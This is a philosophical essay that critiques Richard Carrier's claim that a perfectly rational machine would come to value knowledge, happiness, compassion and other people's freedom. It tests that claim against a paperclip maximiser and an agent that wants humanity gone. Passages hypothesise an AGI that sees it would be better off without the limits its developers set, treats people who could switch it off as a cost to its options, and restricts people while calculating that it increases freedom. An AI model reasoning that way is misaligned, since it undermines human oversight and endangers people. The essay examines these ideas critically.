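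Carrier was right that if "you ought to" means "you would, if you were informed and logical", then facts about what you would do are enough to establish what you ought to do. But the argument depends entirely on that definition. A commenter called tomkow, who thought Carroll's argument was confused, also criticized Carrier's: "You can't argue against definitions, however eccentric, but you can laugh at them." Tomkow suggested that Carrier's definition would let people seriously discuss whether Hitler and Stalin were good men who were just confused about the facts.

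The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing on his blog Rationally Speaking (2013), agreed with Carrier that all oughts are hypothetical, but denied that this makes ethics a branch of science. If you want to prove Pythagoras' theorem, you need certain axioms and deductive steps. That is also a hypothetical imperative, but mathematics is not empirical. He also rejected Carrier's claim that Foot's approach unites Kant, Mill and Aristotle, because Kant and Mill asked which actions are right while Aristotle asked what sort of life to live. Pigliucci seems right on both counts, but the 2025 syllogism doesn't depend on either of the claims he rejected.

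A more damaging charge is that Carrier has renamed prudence, the skill of looking after one's own interests, as morality. Benjamin Cain, a philosophy blogger, makes this charge in *Against Richard Carrier's Case for Natural Morality* (Rants Within the Undead God, 2016). He argues that if an act is moral because it serves the agent's happiness, then clipping your toenails is a moral act. Carrier partly accepts this odd but harmless consequence. He says in his paper that eating well when you can is moral, and that all behaviour is moral or immoral in the sense that the true imperatives either permit or forbid it.

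Cain also argues that goal theory would make an efficient psychopath as moral as a nurse, unless Carrier can appeal to what people would want if they were fully informed. He doubts that this appeal would help, because information may not settle what to value. Fans of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek* could know everything about both and still never agree on which is better. Carrier would have to say that one side is reasoning badly or that the two sides have different moral facts. He can accept different moral facts without giving up his thesis, but then he can't assume that the psychopath and the nurse share the same ones.

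A Rationally Speaking commenter called Disagreeable Me had put a similar case to Carrier, arguing that some slave-owners were perfectly content. By the commenter's account, Carrier replied that this was an empirical question, and that owning slaves would be moral for such owners if they really were better off, though he doubted that they were. The commenter thought that a definition that allows this possibility can't be a definition of morality, and Pigliucci said this was exactly what worried him about reducing ethics to science.

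In his 2025 paper, Carrier gives two replies to this kind of objection. He argues that if the only true moral facts are self-interested ones, it doesn't matter that people would prefer others. He also argues that caring about others because it is good for you is very different from selfishness. The second reply describes many decent people fairly well, but it doesn't remove the problem. Most people think slavery is wrong because of what it does to the slaves. On goal theory, the slaves' suffering gives the owner a reason to stop only if a well-informed owner would find life more satisfying without owning slaves.

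The charge of renaming therefore seems fair. Carrier can still ask why a contented slave-owner should care about any other kind of moral fact, and his critics may have no answer that would move the owner. But an act can be wrong even if nobody can give the person doing it a reason to care. Carrier's usage does help in predicting behaviour, since an agent will act only on reasons that can move it. Such predictions depend on knowing what satisfies the agent, and the psychological evidence Carrier cites is all about human beings.

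## Would a rational machine adopt moral values?

Carrier thinks he can reach moral values without relying on human psychology. His post *The Objective Value Cascade* (2021) argues against nihilism, the view that nothing is really worth valuing. In it, he imagines a conscious, perfectly rational computer. He uses a computer because it would have none of the evolved human desires that could bias its conclusions. He argues that it would still come to value knowledge, a satisfying life and the company of others.

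### From one value to four

Carrier accepts that a machine with no values would do nothing. He illustrates this with the planet Miranda in the film *Serenity*, where a government drug removes everyone's desires and people sit at their desks until they starve. A machine without values would not even care whether it ought to want something, so somebody has to give it a first value. Carrier gives it the desire to know whether anything is worth valuing. He considers this a fair starting point because anyone who asks a machine what it should value has to make it want to answer.

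The computer first checks whether its makers were right to give it this desire. It can search for something worth pursuing, or it can stay inert and never find anything. Carrier puts the chance that there is something to find at 50 percent, using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when no evidence favours either side. If there is, a rational machine would want it, and by refusing to search it might miss it. The computer therefore endorses the desire it started with.

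The exact odds hardly matter, and even one in a thousand would be enough, as long as searching has no downside. One reader tried to make the reasoning precise with the example of an AI that can choose whether to value tuna. Valuing tuna scores +1 in a world that has tuna and −1 in a world that has none, while indifference always scores 0. If the two worlds are equally likely and the AI can't tell which it is in, valuing tuna has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as indifference. If the AI can find out first, it will value tuna only in the world that has it, and its expected score rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

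Carrier found this version too confusing to assess, but it is a sound example of why information is worth having. It also assumes that the AI wants a high score before it has decided what to value, whereas Carrier's computer wants only an answer to its question.

The next two values, knowledge and rationality, follow easily because they help with almost any goal, including answering a question. Few people who worry about AI would disagree, since being well informed would also help a machine pursue a terrible goal.

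The fourth value is eudaimonia, or satisfaction with one's life and oneself. It doesn't help the computer answer its question, so Carrier needs a different kind of argument for it.

### Consulting future selves

Carrier calls the computer before its decision Version 0. It models two possible future selves and asks each whether it would rather be the other. Version 1 neither feels happiness nor cares about it, while Version 2 does both. Version 2 says no, because it would lose something it enjoys. Version 1 says yes once it understands what Version 2 has. Version 0 therefore programs itself to become Version 2. Carrier compares this to a person who has never seen classical art and imagines asking two future selves, one who went to see some and one who didn't, whether it was worth going.

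Version 1's answer is hard to explain because it doesn't care about happiness, so learning that Version 2 is happy should make no difference to it. Elsewhere in the post, Carrier says that the version without desires would have no preference either way, and that the other version wins because nobody argues against it. That is more believable, but it gives Version 0 less basis for a decision. Version 0's only desire is to know whether anything is worth valuing. Learning that Version 2 would be glad of the change satisfies that desire, since Carrier thinks this is the only kind of answer there is. To actually become Version 2, it would also have to care how its future selves fare. Most people do care about that, which is why the art example is persuasive, but Carrier hasn't given the computer that desire.

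The test is also too easy to pass. Suppose Version 2 loves paperclips instead of happiness. It would still refuse to become a version that cares about nothing, and Version 1 would have no more reason to object to paperclips than to happiness. So the test supports wanting something over wanting nothing, but it doesn't determine what to want.

Carrier would choose between desires by running the test again on each pair, and he accepts that some comparisons end in a tie. For example, the computer has no objective reason to prefer human standards of beauty to those of sentient jellyfish, though human standards would serve it better if it were going to live among humans. A happy version of the computer and a paperclip-loving version would each prefer to stay as they are, so that comparison also looks like a tie.

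A reader, Calvin Coran, raised the related problem that a machine able to rewrite itself could make itself feel perfectly satisfied while doing nothing. Carrier replied that a self sitting happily alone in a tube would see, once it understood the alternative, that a self who studied the universe and worked with friends was better off. Coran answered that the self in the tube might already be as content as possible and horrified at the thought of leaving. Carrier responded that mere feelings have no objective value, whereas knowledge and relationships do. But if so, the machine can't be choosing a future just because it would feel more satisfied there, and Carrier needs to give another reason why it should choose knowledge and relationships.

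### Does more valuing make a world more valuable?

Lance Bush, a graduate student in social psychology who rejects moral realism, objected to a more basic step in Carrier's argument. Carrier had claimed that a universe with valuers is objectively worth more than one without, because only the first contains anything that somebody values. Bush replied that having more valuing in it doesn't make the first universe more valuable, since something can only be valuable to somebody, just as a person can only be taller than somebody. He imagined a universe of beings who value making paperclips, screaming at tables or staring at walls but get no happiness from any of it, and he saw no reason to prefer that universe to an empty one. He compared a computer looking for something worth valuing to someone who knows no geometry looking for square circles. The computer might reasonably start by assuming even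 odds of success, but Bush considered the search hopeless.

Carrier replied that Bush had misread him and that he had never claimed anything has value apart from somebody's attitude to it. He said that values are subjective, but that it is an objective fact that people have them, and that the computer is only working out which attitudes it would be best off adopting. When the table-screamers came up again later in the thread, he said one could model their world and another, and ask the inhabitants of each which they would prefer once they understood both.

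With this reply, Carrier in effect grants most of Bush's point. If value is always value to someone, calling a universe "more valuable" means only that someone in it values something. The computer has no reason to bring that universe about unless it already cares what its future self will value. The reply is also hard to reconcile with what Carrier told Coran about the objective value of relationships.

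### Company, compassion and other people's freedom

If the computer does adopt eudaimonia, Carrier argues, it will find that a sociable world offers everything a solitary one does and more, because it can arrange time alone when it has company but can't arrange company when it is alone. He argues similarly that compassion lets a machine share other people's joys without losing any other source of satisfaction. *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* extends the claim to agents who could rewrite all their emotional responses at will. Carrier says they would always choose compassion and honesty, because these bring more joys and fewer miseries.

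The machine would probably lose something by adopting compassion, which brings other people's misery along with their joy and spoils any pleasure that depends on dominating someone. One reader asked why the computer wouldn't make itself a harem of slaves. Carrier answered that a machine without desires would have no interest in slaves. That is true, but it would have no interest in friends either. If Carrier can count the joys of friendship that the machine would feel after reprogramming itself, his reader can also count the joys of mastery it could feel. Carrier would have to show that friendship yields more joy, and his evidence for that comes from human psychology and from games in which other players can retaliate.

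Carrier also derives a rule about how to treat others, which he discussed in an earlier post, *How Not to Live in Zardoz* (2020). According to Carrier, a rational machine would try to maximise the empowerment of all sentient beings, meaning the range of options open to them. Other things being equal, it would free a person trapped in a room. But it would leave a prisoner, or even a suspect, in jail, because a society without a working justice system would lose far more freedom than the prisoner would gain.

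Carrier gives two reasons why the machine would adopt this rule. Empowering others would increase its own options, and it would see that its own satisfaction is objectively no more important than anyone else's. The first reason depends on what the others do with their power, since people who can switch a machine off reduce its options. The second gives the machine little reason to adopt the rule, because on his account all value is subjective. He admits that the machine's own satisfaction will still matter more to it, and under goal theory, agents should act on whatever matters most to them.

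The jail example is also worrying because the machine may leave an innocent suspect in his cell if doing so increases total freedom. The rule protects people only as far as the machine's calculations do. An AI that applied it to everyone could restrict a great many people while calculating that it was increasing freedom.

Carrier doubts that anyone could build a sentient robot that liked being a slave. To cook and clean expertly, it would need rationality, knowledge, independent thought and some contentment with itself. Such a robot could compare itself with a freer version and see that the freer one was better off. It might enjoy housework more than most people do, but it would still bargain for time off and a say in its own life. His argument overlooks a robot that wants a clean house above everything else, and so wants freedom mainly to clean.

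If Carrier is right about robots, the implications for safety are mixed. In 2011 he wanted developers to limit an AGI's power when it first appeared, but by this argument the AGI would immediately see that it would be better off without the limits. He expects it to settle for a cooperative arrangement because unlimited freedom leads to conflict, but how much conflict depends on how well everyone else can resist.

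### The paperclip machine

The cascade begins with a machine that has almost no values, whereas the orthogonality thesis also covers machines that already have a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, set it out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He added that the thesis could be true even if there were moral facts that motivated every fully rational agent, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack some other part of full rationality.

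Carrier doesn't mention Bostrom's thesis by name in the cascade post or the 2025 paper, but he comes close to contradicting it. He says that any reliably rational machine would discover the importance of a sound moral code, and that every rational agent puts its own satisfaction first. Both claims are about rational machines, so they conflict with Bostrom's thesis only if a sufficiently intelligent machine must also be rational in Carrier's sense.

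A machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has good reason to want knowledge and rationality, because they will help it make more. Suppose it considers replacing that goal with eudaimonia. It expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches, since a machine with a rich and satisfying life would spend time on other things. By the only standard it has, switching is worse by 999,999,000 paperclips. It can consult Version 2, the machine it would become, who will truthfully say that the change was wonderful. The machine can believe this and still refuse without making a factual mistake or committing a fallacy, because it was never trying to have a wonderful life.

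Carrier's claim about satisfaction gives a machine that wants paperclips a reason to switch values only if satisfaction means a feeling of contentment and not just getting what one most wants. He then has to explain why the machine must want that feeling more than paperclips.

A paperclip machine would switch goals if rationality required it to set aside its current ones and ask which it would adopt if it started from curiosity alone. Carrier offers the cascade to people for roughly this purpose, to help them find out whether their values are just accidents of evolution. But the machine needn't care whether its goal is an accident.

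Carrier conceded to one reader that a machine built to find the worst possible state would end up inert, like the people of Miranda, because it would never find out whether there was a better state. He called the machine "hobbled" and said nobody should take advice from it. He could say the same of the paperclip machine, but that machine would still be dangerous.

The cascade is more plausible for a machine that resembles a person, with many conflicting desires and some doubt about which matter. Such a machine might discover that good company and a satisfying life served most of its desires, and give up the rest. Whether any AI will be like that depends on how people build it.

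### An agent that wants humanity gone

A reader of the 2025 paper put a harder case to Carrier, in which a powerful agent wants the human race to end. The agent has calculated everything correctly, faces no risk of failure or retaliation, and would get complete and lasting satisfaction from succeeding. The reader asked whether ending humanity would then be moral for that agent. Carrier replied that the reader was describing a lunatic, and that the first step would be to ask why the agent wanted this and look for a compromise.

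The reader pointed out that this avoided the question. If being rational just means being consistent, well informed and effective, it doesn't rule out any goal, and wanting humanity gone could be as rational as wanting a pleasant dinner. If Carrier's theory does rule it out, its definition of rationality must include something more. Carrier answered that such an aim is "objectively pointless", referred the reader to the cascade, and said that anyone who met a person irrationally bent on mass murder ought to kill them.

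But the aim does have a point for this agent, because the reader stipulated that it would bring lasting satisfaction, which Carrier says every rational agent wants most. To call the aim pointless, Carrier needs a standard that applies regardless of what the agent finds satisfying, and he told Bush that he doesn't believe in values of that kind.

He would do better to reject the stipulation and say that no informed agent would be fully satisfied by human extinction, because the agent would lose everything people could offer it. That may well be true of most agents, but it is a prediction about their psychology and doesn't follow from rationality. The answer he gave adds a premise about which aims are worth having. Whether or not one calls that a moral premise, he relies on it where he had claimed to rely on rationality. His advice to kill the agent also doesn't help when nobody is able to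 do so.

### Bad starting values

Carrier recognises exceptions. Besides the man-eating ants, he gives hostile AI like that in the *Terminator* films as a case where no bargain might be possible, so he wants AGI developers to take a machine's "starting value-set" seriously. The starting values will constrain which imperatives the machine can rationally adopt, and he warns that a badly designed machine could get permanently stuck in an irrational way of making decisions.

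This is sensible advice, but it fits awkwardly with the cascade. In the same reply, Carrier says that even an AI without values would arrive at honesty, compassion and reasonableness. If reasoning leads every machine to those values, a bad start should only delay it. But if a bad start can trap a machine permanently, the outcome depends on whether the machine can and will revise its final goals, and Carrier gives no reason to expect this from intelligence alone. He can save his claim by saying that the trapped machine isn't truly rational, but that doesn't count against Bostrom's thesis, and developers would still have to choose an AI's values as carefully as if Carrier were wrong.

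To challenge the thesis itself, a realist has to show that intelligence and moral concern are hard to separate. In 2020 the philosopher Peter Railton hypothesized that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. If so, a machine with high general intelligence might also respond to ethical considerations, and nobody could easily remove that responsiveness without damaging its other abilities. Railton cited cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence of such a connection in humans.

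His argument has an advantage over Carrier's because it concerns how a mind acquires its abilities and doesn't require a finished machine to abandon its goal. Researchers could also test it by removing a capable system's moral responses. If the system's other abilities stayed intact, that would count against the argument. But responding to ethical considerations is different from caring about them. A con artist, for example, has to be very good at noticing what frightens or reassures people, and uses that knowledge to rob them.

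The behaviour of current AI systems can't show whether a rational machine would adopt moral values. Developers train these systems on human writing and then reinforce the conduct they want, so a chatbot that advocates compassion may only show that the training worked. A chatbot that lies or cheats doesn't refute Carrier either, because he can say that it lacked information or reasoned badly, and he doesn't think chatbots reason at all. Experiments can show how well values learned in training carry over to unfamiliar situations, but they can't test Carrier's claim, because it is about a perfectly rational agent and nobody has such an agent to study.
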